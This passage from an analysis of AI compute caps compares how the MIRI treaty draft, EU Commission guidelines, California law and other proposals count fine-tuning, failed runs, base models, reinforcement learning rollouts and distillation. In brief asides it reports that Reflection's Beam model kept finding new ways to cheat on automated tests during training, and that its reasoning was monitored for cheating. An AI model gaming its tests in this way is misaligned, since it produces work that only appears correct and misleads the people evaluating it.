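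A note on Article IV says that the lower cap is meant for models created before the agreement. A new model would then face only the main cap, which would remove most of the difficulty with mid-training. But the definition of post-training also covers new models, and the definition of the lower threshold mentions older models only as an example, after "e.g."

The difference is large in practice. Take a new model whose pretraining used 7×10^23 FLOP:

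| Reading | Support in the report | Further training allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The lower cap applies to each later run | Articles II and IV | Any number of runs, up to 10^23 FLOP each |
| The lower cap applies only to older models | Note on Article IV | Any number of runs, up to 10^24 FLOP each |
| The main cap applies to the model's total | "Total training FLOP" in the main body | 3×10^23 FLOP altogether |

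The reading in the first row has the strongest support, because the articles are the proposed law and the notes are commentary. But it fits the drafters' aims less well, because they want to prevent large modifications to existing models, and a series of small runs can add up to one. In a later explanation of the thresholds, MIRI says that people may post-train older models "up to" the lower threshold, which sounds like an allowance for each model.

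One solution would be to count training that continues from a model's existing parameters as part of the run that produced them. Restarts would then belong to the original run, while a search that trained 100 models from scratch would still count as 100 runs. But the rule would also join every fine-tuning stage to the pretraining before it, so the cap would become a cumulative limit on each model, and the drafters would need a separate exception for older models already over it. A time limit, like the five seconds in the nuclear treaty, would avoid this by counting training as part of the same run only if it resumed within, say, 90 days. Any such number would be arbitrary, but both states would know it in advance.

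### Failed runs and experiments

The texts also disagree about training that leaves nothing in the finished model. Suppose a developer's first attempt fails after 4×10^23 FLOP. The researchers discard it, correct the mistake and train a new model from scratch with 8×10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft is most naturally read as treating these as two runs, each below the cap. The Commission would count only the second attempt toward the new model, because the first contributed only lessons for the researchers. Aguirre's rule in Keep the Future Human gives the same figure, because people decided to discard the failed attempt. Casper and colleagues would count the whole project, 1.2×10^24 FLOP.

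The case for leaving out failed runs is that a discarded model's parameters add nothing to the capability of the model that replaces it. If failed runs counted, two states could train identical models and only the one with worse luck would be in breach. Developers would also have a reason to skip small experiments that might reveal a problem before a large run.

Casper and colleagues worry more about incentives. They argue that developers will find reasons to leave compute out when a low total benefits them, and that excluding discarded branches would hide a substantial part of the work. Their rule also has a technical argument behind it. The final run may succeed only because developers found the right settings in earlier trials, so the failed trials contributed to the result even though none of their parameters survive.

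Counting compute by project is also difficult when projects share research. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that basic research may serve several later models and that a company's research is never neatly divided between them. They propose a report that auditors can check, with an entry for each activity that gives its purpose, the calculation and the reasons for any exemption. This would help a regulator see what a developer had left out. Under a treaty cap, the two states would still need a rule for dividing shared research between projects before they could say whether any project was over the limit.

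The exclusions are less precise than they look, because both depend on what people did with the results. Suppose the developer keeps the best model from the search over 100 settings. If a researcher reads the scores and discards the other 99 models, Aguirre's rule counts only the 5×10^22 FLOP used to train the one that was kept. If a program makes the same choice automatically, a different score in any trial could have changed which model was kept, so all 100 trials belong to the compute causal graph and the total is 5×10^24 FLOP. A state could argue that picking the highest score from a list hardly involves human judgement in either case.

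The Commission's guidelines do not mention such searches, and their principles could support counting either one trial or all 100. They exclude experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans", which suggests counting one. Yet for synthetic data they include discarded samples, because generating them was necessary to obtain the selected ones. By that reasoning, all 100 trials should count. The exclusion is also harder to apply if an AI agent reads the results of a failed experiment and adjusts the next run, since a human may never learn the lesson.

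## Does compute already spent on a base model count?

Even if two states agree on when a run began, its starting parameters may come from a much larger earlier computation. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells software for programmers, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose parameters the Chinese developer Moonshot had published for anyone to use. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the same remark as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a smaller share of the total if Cursor also did a lot of reinforcement learning.

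Suppose Moonshot used a round 3×10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. Cursor then added 9×10^24 to turn it into Composer 2. Composer 2's total is 9×10^24 FLOP if Moonshot's compute is left out and 1.2×10^25 if it is included. The EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two.

### Why drafters disagree

If the compute already spent on a base model does not count toward a cap, a developer can exceed the cap in stages. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe this potential loophole in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Instead of training a stronger model from scratch, the developer continues training an old one on general data.

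On the other side, fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the pretraining compute, and it mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has. At the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. If each version's count included all of Llama's training compute, inspectors would have to deal with thousands of large totals that hardly depended on what the fine-tuners did.

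Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a compromise for reporting rules: ignore further training until it adds up to 15 per cent of the original compute, then count it. They start from a scaling law in which prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Measured error varies by about 1 per cent, so they look for a fall of 2 per cent, which is unlikely to be chance. To achieve that, compute has to grow by a factor of

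0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

The scaling law describes more pretraining of the same general kind, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning or specialised data. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. Their rule also makes the count jump when further training reaches about 15 per cent of the base model's compute. If a base model took 8.8×10^23 FLOP, another 1.3×10^23 is just under 15 per cent and adds nothing to the count, but another 1.4×10^23 counts in full and brings the total to 1.02×10^24.

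### What the drafts add to the total

MIRI's draft never adds the base model's compute. Its lower cap of 10^23 FLOP per run is about 3 per cent of the compute used to train a base model at 3×10^24 FLOP. All of Cursor's work would fall under this cap, including the stage that *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* calls further pretraining on code.

Because the lower cap is a fixed number, the draft gives developers a reason to discard small models instead of building on them. A developer with an old model that took 10^22 FLOP is not allowed to add 2×10^23 FLOP in one run, although the total would be far below the main cap, but may train a new model from scratch with 9×10^23 FLOP.

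Under Aguirre's rule in Keep the Future Human, a fine-tuned model's total includes the base model's full total and any computation used to prepare the fine-tuning data. The rule traces computation back until it reaches a significant change by a human. That makes sense for text, which people can rewrite. But it is hard to see how anyone could rewrite billions of parameters by hand, so for reused parameters the tracing rarely stops before the first model in the chain.

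Dalrymple's 2023 rules also include base models, but their cut-off is a date, September 2021. A safe harbour spares some developers the work of tracing inputs. They need not account for earlier inputs if every value in the computation starts in one of two ways:

- as a random number drawn from a bell curve
- as data that provably existed before September 2021, joined together in random order

Training a new model on an old archive of web pages would qualify if the developer could prove the archive's age, but fine-tuning a model from 2025 would not. The random order presumably stops developers from using a recent model to arrange old material into a more useful sequence.

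A model's parameters are also data, so a developer could argue that a model published in 2020 qualifies as old material. This matters little today, because models that old are weak. But if a treaty moved the cutoff date to the day it took effect, developers could build on any existing model without counting the compute used to train it.

If a developer starts from existing parameters, the European Commission counts the compute used to produce them, as it does for merged parameters. This applies to the cumulative count, which determines whether a model belongs to the AI Act's highest class, "systemic risk".

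*California SB 53* (2025) is less clear. Its count includes "the original training run" and later "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A regulator could read "original training run" as the run that produced the base model, whoever carried it out, or only as a run by the same developer. The law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined by the computing power that person has used or intends to use. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9×10^25 operations and another adds 2×10^25. If both runs count, the resulting model is over the law's threshold of 10^26, but neither company has used that much itself, so arguably neither has any duties.

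Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that this provision applied only if the base model was already above 10^26 operations. A developer could have started with a model just below that threshold and used as much compute again to fine-tune it without triggering the provision.

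### The EU's one-third test

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the test never applies to the original developer. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification.

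For a base model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 10^24 FLOP. A company that adds 9×10^23 FLOP has no new duties, while one that adds 1.1×10^24 becomes a provider. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. A fixed number would include modest changes to large models but miss thorough changes to small ones.

If the company cannot know or estimate the base model's training compute, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for any other model. A base model trained with 3×10^24 would normally be in the second group, so the threshold would fall from 10^24 to 3.3×10^22, thirty times lower. A company that used 5×10^22 to modify that model would become a provider only if it could not know or estimate the base model's compute.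 The company also has to know which group the base model is in, which usually depends on the figure it lacks.

The test can also leave a model above 10^25 FLOP with no one responsible for it. If the base model took 8×10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5×10^24, the total is 1.05×10^25. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company does not become a provider, and the first company did not do the extra training. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and could decide such a case differently. A series of companies could raise the total further, each adding slightly less than a third to the previous company's model. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this by adding all the further training together before applying their 15 per cent figure.

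In July 2025 the Commission wrote that few modifications might meet its test. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times the base model's compute within a year, nine times the level the test requires. *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85 per cent for Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026 and built on the same Kimi model.

### Three test cases

To make the rules easier to compare, this section applies a cap of 10^24 FLOP to each, regardless of the number its drafters chose. MIRI's draft also keeps its lower cap for post-training.

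| Rule | DeepSeek-V3, fine-tuned with 10^21 FLOP | Average of two unrelated models, 6×10^23 FLOP each | Base model with a secret total, fine-tuned with 5×10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^21: lawful | Almost zero: lawful | 5×10^22: lawful with approval |
| Keep the Future Human; Dalrymple | 3.3×10^24: over | 1.2×10^24: over | Unknown |
| European Commission | 3.3×10^24, but no new provider | 1.2×10^24: over | Unknown; the fallback decides who has duties |
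| State of California | 3.3×10^24 or 10^21, depending on the reading | Unclear | Unknown or 5×10^22, depending on the reading |

With a low cap, a causal-history count would prohibit any further training of an open model such as DeepSeek-V3, even a student's small fine-tune or an attempt to remove a dangerous ability. Aguirre avoids this with a much higher cap, about 300 times V3's total. A treaty that combined Aguirre's count with MIRI's number would need an exception for existing models, with its own limit. MIRI's lower cap serves as that limit.

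Merging two models of 100 billion parameters by averaging them takes about 2×10^11 operations, which one AI chip can do in well under a second. A plain average is probably not a training run under MIRI's draft, because the definition requires optimisation by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Trying many mixtures and keeping the one with the best score would be a search, but it would normally use far less than 10^22 FLOP. The draft therefore places almost no limit on merging. SB 53 refers to a single "original training run", but a merged model has two.

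Adding both totals can count the same compute twice if the averaged models share a base. They usually do, because models trained separately arrange what they learn in different ways, and averaging them usually fails. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^23 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 1.5×10^23 each, and averages them. Each version has a total of 7.5×10^23, so adding the two gives 1.5×10^24, but the chips performed only 9×10^23 operations. Aguirre defines the compute causal graph as a set of computations, so each one counts once and the model is under the cap. The Commission includes the compute used to train the combined parameters but does not mention shared ancestors, so two states could interpret its rule in opposite ways. A sentence requiring each operation to count once per model would settle the question.

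**A secret base model.** MIRI's rule works best here, because inspectors need to know only the compute of the new run and that it started from a trained model. A causal-history count also requires the base model's training compute, which the state may have no way to get. If the parameters are public, anyone can count them, but they can't tell how many tokens the developer used. A model with 30 billion active parameters would take about 9×10^23 FLOP to train on 5 trillion tokens, which is below the cap, but 5.4×10^24 FLOP on 30 trillion, which is more than five times the cap.

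A regulator can try asking a developer how much compute it used to train a base model. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A treaty could give its inspectors a similar power, but not over companies in countries that had not joined. It could also treat a base model as over the cap until someone shows otherwise. Developers who wanted others to build on their models would then have a reason to publish the compute figure. This rule would burden people who had chosen a base model in good faith but could not make its developer disclose the figure.

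### Which state is responsible?

Moonshot is in Beijing and Cursor is in San Francisco, so Composer 2 is also an example of a model trained in two countries. MIRI's draft bars each state from conducting prohibited runs or permitting "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. China would be responsible for Kimi's training and the United States for Cursor's. No operation would count twice, because the base model's compute would count only toward the run that used it.

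The draft is less clear when one run involves two countries. If an American company trains a model in a data centre in Norway, both states could have to report the run, because the company is in one jurisdiction and the chips are in the other. A similar problem arises with fine-tuning through an online service, where a customer in one country uploads examples and a developer in another adjusts the parameters on its own chips. The Commission suggests that control of the parameters may be an important factor, and here the developer controls them. But MIRI's draft does not define "conduct", so a state could argue that the customer conducted the run by ordering the training and choosing the data.

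Under a causal-history count, the same operations can appear in more than one total. Suppose a developer in state A publishes a base model that took 7×10^23 FLOP, and a developer in state B adds 4×10^23. A's operations count toward the base model and again toward B's model, which reaches 1.1×10^24. This causes no error under a cap on each model, because the cap limits the computation behind any single model, but it would cause an error if a treaty gave each state a total allowance and added up the totals for its models.

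It is harder to decide who broke the treaty. B took the step that crossed the cap, but A used almost two-thirds of the compute. Blaming B seems natural, since A could not know what others would do with the parameters. But if B has not joined the treaty, blaming B means that no member state has broken it, and A cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Holding A responsible would avoid this problem but could make it too risky to publish any large model. Slaughter and May note that both companies can have duties under the EU's rules, but a regulator assigning paperwork to companies does not have to decide which government is in breach.

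Aguirre's enforcement plan does not settle this either. Custodians of AI hardware would report the computation done on their chips to a national and an international agency. The custodian in B would correctly report 4×10^23 FLOP. To find the model's total, the international agency would also need a record of which base model the developer used and a reliable compute figure for it from A. If A first declared 5.5×10^23 FLOP and later corrected this to 7×10^23, the total for B's model would rise from 9.5×10^23 to 1.1×10^24, putting B over the cap because of an error in A's records.

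## How is reinforcement learning counted?

A developer declaring 4×10^23 FLOP of further training must first decide which operations to count. This is easy for supervised fine-tuning, because nearly all the arithmetic goes into adjusting the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning also runs the model to generate attempts at a task, often on more chips than are used to adjust the parameters. MIRI's draft leaves open whether generating these attempts counts as training.

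### One step from start to finish

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup. It divides the chips into generators, which run the model, and trainers, which adjust it. Each step starts with 48 mathematics problems. The generators write 16 attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. That makes 768 rollouts of up to about 14,000 tokens each. This is ordinary generation and doesn't change the model's parameters.

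A grader then scores the rollouts. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, which takes almost no computation. The software then subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts at a problem from each attempt's score. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt ends up with 0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. The update will make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

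If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the rollouts are wasted, because they cannot change the model. Khatri and colleagues leave them out of the update.

Only the update changes the parameters. The trainers run the model forward over the remaining rollouts, run the backward pass, adjust the parameters and send the new ones to the generators. The forward pass repeats work that the generators have already done, because the backward pass needs intermediate results that the generators do not keep.

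In large systems these stages overlap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes such a system in unusual detail. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token, and Reflection trained it to write software and use tools. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2 per cent took more than an hour. To avoid waiting for rollouts to finish, the generators switch to new parameters partway through, so several versions of the model may have written a single rollout. Reflection discards rollouts that miss a deadline, and keeps a group only if enough of its rollouts finish. In one run, a large equipment fault destroyed about 7 per cent of the groups in a batch.

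### Two operations to generate, six to update

For a model with P active parameters, generating a token takes about 2P operations and training on it takes about 6P. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses these two figures to compare the compute of its experiments. Let k be the share of generated tokens that the update uses. For every token in the update, the generators have written 1/k tokens, at a cost of 2P/k. P cancels out, so generation's share of the total is

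(2/k) / (2/k + 6)

| Share of tokens used (k) | Generation, per token used | Update, per token used | Generation's share | Total compared with updates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2P | 6P | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4P | 6P | 40% | 1.7 times |
| 0.25 | 8P | 6P | 57% | 2.3 times |
| 0.1 | 20P | 6P | 77% | 4.3 times |

Suppose a developer's updates take 5×10^22 FLOP and train on a quarter of the generated tokens. The updates alone use half of MIRI's lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, but including the rollouts brings the total to about 1.2×10^23, above the cap.

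The simple formula leaves out several computations. Some methods also run a frozen older copy of the model, called a reference model, over each rollout to stop the new version from drifting too far. This adds about 2P operations for each token used. The training formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes a reference model, although its developers sometimes drop it for mathematics. Other methods train a value function, a second model that predicts how well an unfinished rollout will score. If it is as large as the main model, training it takes another 6P operations per token.

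Engineering choices can also lead two developers who train on the same rollouts to report different totals. To save memory, Reflection's trainers discard intermediate results in the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass, which raises the operation count of an update from about 6P to 8P per token. The European Commission excludes this repeated work. MIRI's draft counts operations "done", which would include it. Generators also differ in how much they recalculate. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the generators reprocess the text of unfinished rollouts every time new parameters arrive, whereas Khatri and colleagues' generators continue with the old intermediate results.

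### Why generation takes up so many chips

Generation can take most of the chip time even when it accounts for a small share of the operations. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, and it can apply them to only one new token in each rollout, because each token depends on the ones before it. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle much of the time. During an update, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of its tokens at once.

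*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a setup with 16 chips for rollouts and 8 for updates. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 inference chips for each training chip. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, estimates that rollouts took about 5 times as much compute as training for the 32-billion-parameter model and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures compare chip use, and the training chips spent 75 per cent of their time waiting for rollouts.

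Chip time is therefore a poor guide to FLOP. Suppose a developer uses four generator chips for each trainer chip and discards none of their output. The generators make up 80 per cent of the chips but perform 25 per cent of the operations. An inspector who assumed that every chip worked at the trainers' speed would overstate the total by a factor of almost four.

### Is a rollout part of a training run?

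Scher and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an example of training. But their definition of training depends on optimising parameters, and generating a rollout doesn't change the parameters.

A state that wanted to leave rollouts out of its count could point out that they are technically inference. The drafters' scheme for monitoring chips begins by separating inference on existing models from the training of new ones. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models also excludes methods that do not change parameters, such as prompting.

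The case for including rollouts is stronger. The draft names reinforcement learning as a whole, which cannot work without rollouts. The same definition of methods lists data generation alongside training algorithms. Leaving out rollouts would also encourage developers to generate many attempts and train on only a few. A developer could generate 100 attempts of equal length, train only on the best one, and declare 6P operations out of every 206P, or about 3 per cent.

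If rollouts count, discarded ones should too, since the draft measures operations done, useful or not. It is less clear whether the scoring and the software the model practises on also count.

Scoring can take a lot of compute when another model does it. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a generative reward model to assess each answer against criteria written for that task. If a judge as large as the trained model reads every rollout once, it adds 2P per generated token. At k=0.1, this raises the total from 26P to 46P for each token used. Reflection's judge uses much less compute because it reads only the final change to the software, and only if that change passes the automatic tests. A judge can stop the trained model from learning to cheat on the tests, so its scores affect that model's parameters. But the judge's own parameters stay fixed, and it may run on different chips. Mellum2's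 developers run all their scoring on a separate cluster, where an inspector watching only the training chips would not see it.

Under MIRI's draft, training a reward model counts as a separate run with its own compute limit, because a reward model is an AI with its own parameters.

A count of floating-point operations would include little of the computation in software environments, because compiling and testing software is mostly whole-number arithmetic on ordinary processors. Beam, for example, was trained in sandboxes, isolated computers where it could edit files, run programs and test its work. Reflection spread these sandboxes over more than 20 clusters in four regions. The causal-history count in Keep the Future Human would include all of their computation.

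Some environments involve a lot of floating-point computation, such as when a robot practises in a physics simulator or a tool call sends a question to another AI model. If an outside company runs that model, the developer may not know how much compute the answer took. A task could also require the model to train a small classifier inside its sandbox, which would be a separate training run under MIRI's draft and arguably also part of the larger run.

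The environment can itself be a trained model. *DRILL* (2026) describes training robot controllers on rollouts generated by a world model, which predicts what would happen after each of the robot's actions. Training the world model took 7,200 chip-hours (42 per cent of the total), and reinforcement learning on the rollouts took 4,800 (28 per cent). Counting only the controller's run would leave out the world model's training, which was the largest item.

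### The Commission's answer

The annex on counting in the European Commission's guidelines says developers should include in the cumulative count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This general rule covers rollouts, although the annex does not mention them. The rule that includes discarded synthetic data also supports counting them, because rollouts are also text that a model generates for training. Under this rule, a developer who trains on the best of 100 attempts has to count all 100.

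The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models and gives reward models and value functions as examples. A world model like the one in *DRILL* would probably be excluded too. The forward passes used to run a reward model should count, because the exclusion covers only training and the scores help make the model being trained more capable. Purely diagnostic work does not count. Running Beam's judge would count because its verdicts changed the scores. Reflection also monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating but did not train directly on what it found, so any compute for that monitoring would probably not count.

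The exclusion has a practical justification, since one reward model can serve several projects and a developer may have bought or downloaded it. But the exclusion also favors designs that use a separate value function. If one developer trains a value function as large as the main model and another uses group averages instead, the first may use almost twice as much training compute as the second but report nearly the same amount.

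For models below the AI Act's systemic-risk class, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, counting only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Rollouts contribute to updates, but whether they do so directly is debatable. Suppose a company modifies a base model that took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so its threshold under the one-third test is 10^24 FLOP. Its updates take 6×10^23 FLOP and use a quarter of the generated tokens, so the rollouts take 8×10^23 FLOP. The company becomes a provider if the rollouts count, because its total is then 1.4×10^24 FLOP, and otherwise has no new duties.

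Compute used to serve customers is also hard to classify, because the answers can become training material. *ROSE* (2026) proposes generating rollouts on chips that normally serve users, since both tasks are inference. The same chip might then produce customer answers and rollouts with the same software. Suppose a model answers a million questions, users rate 10,000 of the answers, and the developer uses the rated answers for reinforcement learning. One state could count the compute used for those 10,000 answers. Another could count none, because the model would have generated them anyway. A third could count the compute for all million, treating the unrated answers like discarded samples. The Commission's reason for counting discarded samples is weak here, since the developer generated all the answers to serve customers and not to obtain the selected ones.

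### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

All post-training took 0.2 per cent of the chip time for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The next month DeepSeek released R1-Zero, trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone. Khatri and colleagues put that training at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute for pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported in December 2025 that post-training cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining. A tenth of V3's pretraining compute would be about 3.3×10^23 FLOP, more than three times MIRI's lower cap.

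Other companies' reinforcement learning compute also grew quickly over the same period. Khatri and colleagues report that it increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and by a similar amount between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Pretraining still took most of the chip time in some projects, such as *Olmo 3*, whose developers spent about nine days post-training the 32-billion-parameter model.

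Beam reversed the proportions, with reinforcement learning taking about 2.2 times as much chip time as pretraining. Reflection pretrained the model on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for about four weeks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model was still improving when reinforcement learning ended, with no sign of a plateau. Beam is only one model, but it is recent and its hardware figures are specific.

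The ratio is probably lower when measured in FLOP, because most of those chips were generating rollouts. Beam's pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Reflection reports more than 100 million rollouts but doesn't give the total number of tokens generated. If the rollouts averaged 20,000 tokens and the updates used all of them, 100 million would take about 3.7×10^23 FLOP, or 11 per cent of pretraining compute. If they averaged 100,000 tokens, they would take about 1.9×10^24 FLOP, or 56 per cent. Both estimates leave out attention, the judge and the text that tools sent back to the model.

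Some evidence also suggests that larger budgets favour reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to solve chess puzzles and split fixed amounts of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in different ways. They counted generating rollouts as part of reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, judged on its first attempt at each puzzle, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent at low budgets to 32 per cent at high ones. When the larger models had 16 attempts, extra pretraining often helped more than extra reinforcement learning. Chess is also far simpler than the work Beam does, so the percentages may not apply to large language models.

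### Rules written for pretraining

Some counting rules assume that every forward pass has a matching backward pass. The Commission's guidelines describe training compute as the number of full passes, forward and backward together, multiplied by the operations in each. But the formula below that description multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a full pass. In pretraining, there are as many forward passes as full passes, so the results are the same. In reinforcement learning, the formula would count 6P operations for every token that the model only generates. At k=0.1, it would give 66P for each token used, instead of the correct 26P. Developers may choose another method, so the mistake need not lead to a wrong total, but a treaty that copied the formula would make the mistake binding.

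The reporting rule in MIRI's draft, which requires the training data and a FLOP estimate in advance, is harder to fix. Developers can meet it for pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the model writes much of the data during the run, and the total FLOP depends on how long its answers become and how many the developer discards. For example, Reflection changed Beam's mix of tasks five times during the run and revised the judge's criteria as the model found new ways to cheat.

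The state could instead submit the tasks, the scoring software and a maximum number of operations. Inspectors could then keep a running total and stop the run when it reached the maximum. This would work only if the draft specified whether generation and scoring count toward the total.

Which of MIRI's caps applies also depends on when reinforcement learning happens. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pretraining method that rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token after reasoning about it. Under MIRI's draft, a developer could use up to 10^24 FLOP on this method during pretraining, but only 10^23 in a later run.

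## Does compute used to produce training data count?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, while in distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student may train only on the teacher's text, or it may learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher outputs.

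Training a student model on text from a teacher model takes compute for three things besides training the student: training the teacher, generating the text the developer keeps, and generating the text it discards. Suppose a teacher has 40 billion active parameters and took 3×10^24 FLOP to train. It generates 20 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a student with 10 billion parameters on the best tenth. The table uses the usual 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it.

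| Cost | FLOP | Scher and colleagues | European Commission | Keep the Future Human | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2×10^23 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating the kept text | 1.6×10^23 | Probably not | Counts, unless the data is public | Counts | Counts, unless the data was already open |
| Generating the discarded text | 1.4×10^24 | Probably not | Counts, unless the data is public | Counts if a program did the selecting | Counts |
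| Training the teacher | 3×10^24 | Separate run | Does not count | Counts | Counts, unless the teacher was already open |

If the teacher and the data are both private, the student's total is 1.2×10^23 FLOP under MIRI's draft, 1.7×10^24 under the Commission's rule and 4.7×10^24 under the other two. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore allow the student only under MIRI's draft.

The ratio of generation compute to training compute does not depend on the amount of data. If the teacher has T parameters, the student has S, and the developer keeps a fraction k of the generated tokens, generation takes T/(3kS) times as much compute as training the student. This ratio is 13 in the example and would be 1.3 if the developer kept every token.

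### Does the EU count the teacher?

The annex to the EU's guidance lists the compute used to train a parent model for distillation among the items that developers need not include. Lawyers have still read the guidance in opposite ways. The law firm DLA Piper, on its blog Technology's Legal Edge, tells companies that they must take into account the FLOP used to create the original model when they count compute for a distilled one.

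DLA Piper's claim is about the 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models, but its reading does not hold there either. For that test, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's own parameters, and training a teacher model does not update the student's parameters. The firm's sentence also covers quantized models, which are copies stored at lower precision. Its reading is better supported for these, because a quantized model keeps the original's parameters.

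Some of the confusion may come from the drafting history. Casper and colleagues, writing about an earlier draft, list the Commission as counting teacher models. That draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), includes synthetic data generation because it feeds directly into training, but its passage on what to count does not mention training the teacher. The final guidelines settle the question for ordinary distillation, though they are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the AI Act differently.

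A developer can build a student from part of the teacher, for example by keeping every second layer, and then distil the rest of the teacher's abilities into it. One provision of the guidelines includes the compute behind reused parameters, another excludes the compute used to train a distillation teacher, and the guidelines don't say which takes priority. If the teacher took 9.5×10^24 FLOP and the student's own training and data took 8×10^23, the student's total is either 1.03×10^25, which is above the AI Act's threshold, or 8×10^23, which is far below it.

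### Discarded samples and public data

The Commission counts discarded samples but not failed experiments, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a developer writes five sets of instructions for the teacher, generates a trillion tokens with each, and uses only the fifth batch. The first four batches could be failed experiments, since people read the results and improved the instructions, in which case only one trillion generated tokens count. They could also be discarded samples, since the developer generated five batches and selected one, in which case all five trillion count.

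The final guidelines clarify that compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, as Orrick notes. The Commission's reason is that such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. But the exemption does not depend on who published the data, so the developer in the example above could post the 2 trillion selected tokens online before training on them. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the compute used to generate both the selected and the discarded tokens would then be excluded, and the total would fall from 1.7×10^24 FLOP to 1.2×10^23.

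Casper and colleagues anticipate this problem. They would also exempt open resources, because records of their origin are often inconsistent and anyone can already use them. But they suggest that regulators may want to keep counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. They treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, but two companies with an informal understanding could still publish data for each other.

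Counting the compute used to generate data also affects what developers buy. Casper and colleagues point out that machine-written data takes a lot of computation but is cheaper than human-written data, which takes none. They recommend a separate threshold for spending, so that a developer cannot escape regulation by switching between the two.

### Data generation in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues do not include data generation among their examples of training runs. Generating training data with an existing model is inference, which the agreement allows. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10^24, are both above the cap of 10^24 FLOP and free to download. A developer could generate data with either one and then use up to the full cap to train a new model on it.

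The draft's list of approved techniques offers another way to restrict distillation. The agreement's technical body could leave distillation off the list, or approve it only with weak teacher models. Inspectors would also have access to all the training data. These measures would control synthetic data without counting the compute used to produce it, but two states would have to agree on which teachers are too strong.

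The count is uncertain when the teacher runs during training. Suppose the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The developer can run the teacher alongside the student, in the same program and on the same chips, or run it a month earlier and save the results. Both approaches use the same number of operations. If the two models run together, a state could reasonably say that the teacher's operations belong to the process that optimises the student, whereas running the teacher earlier looks like ordinary inference. With the parameter counts in the example, the teacher takes 8×10^10 operations per token and the student 6×10^10, so counting the teacher more than doubles the total.

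### What a narrow count misses

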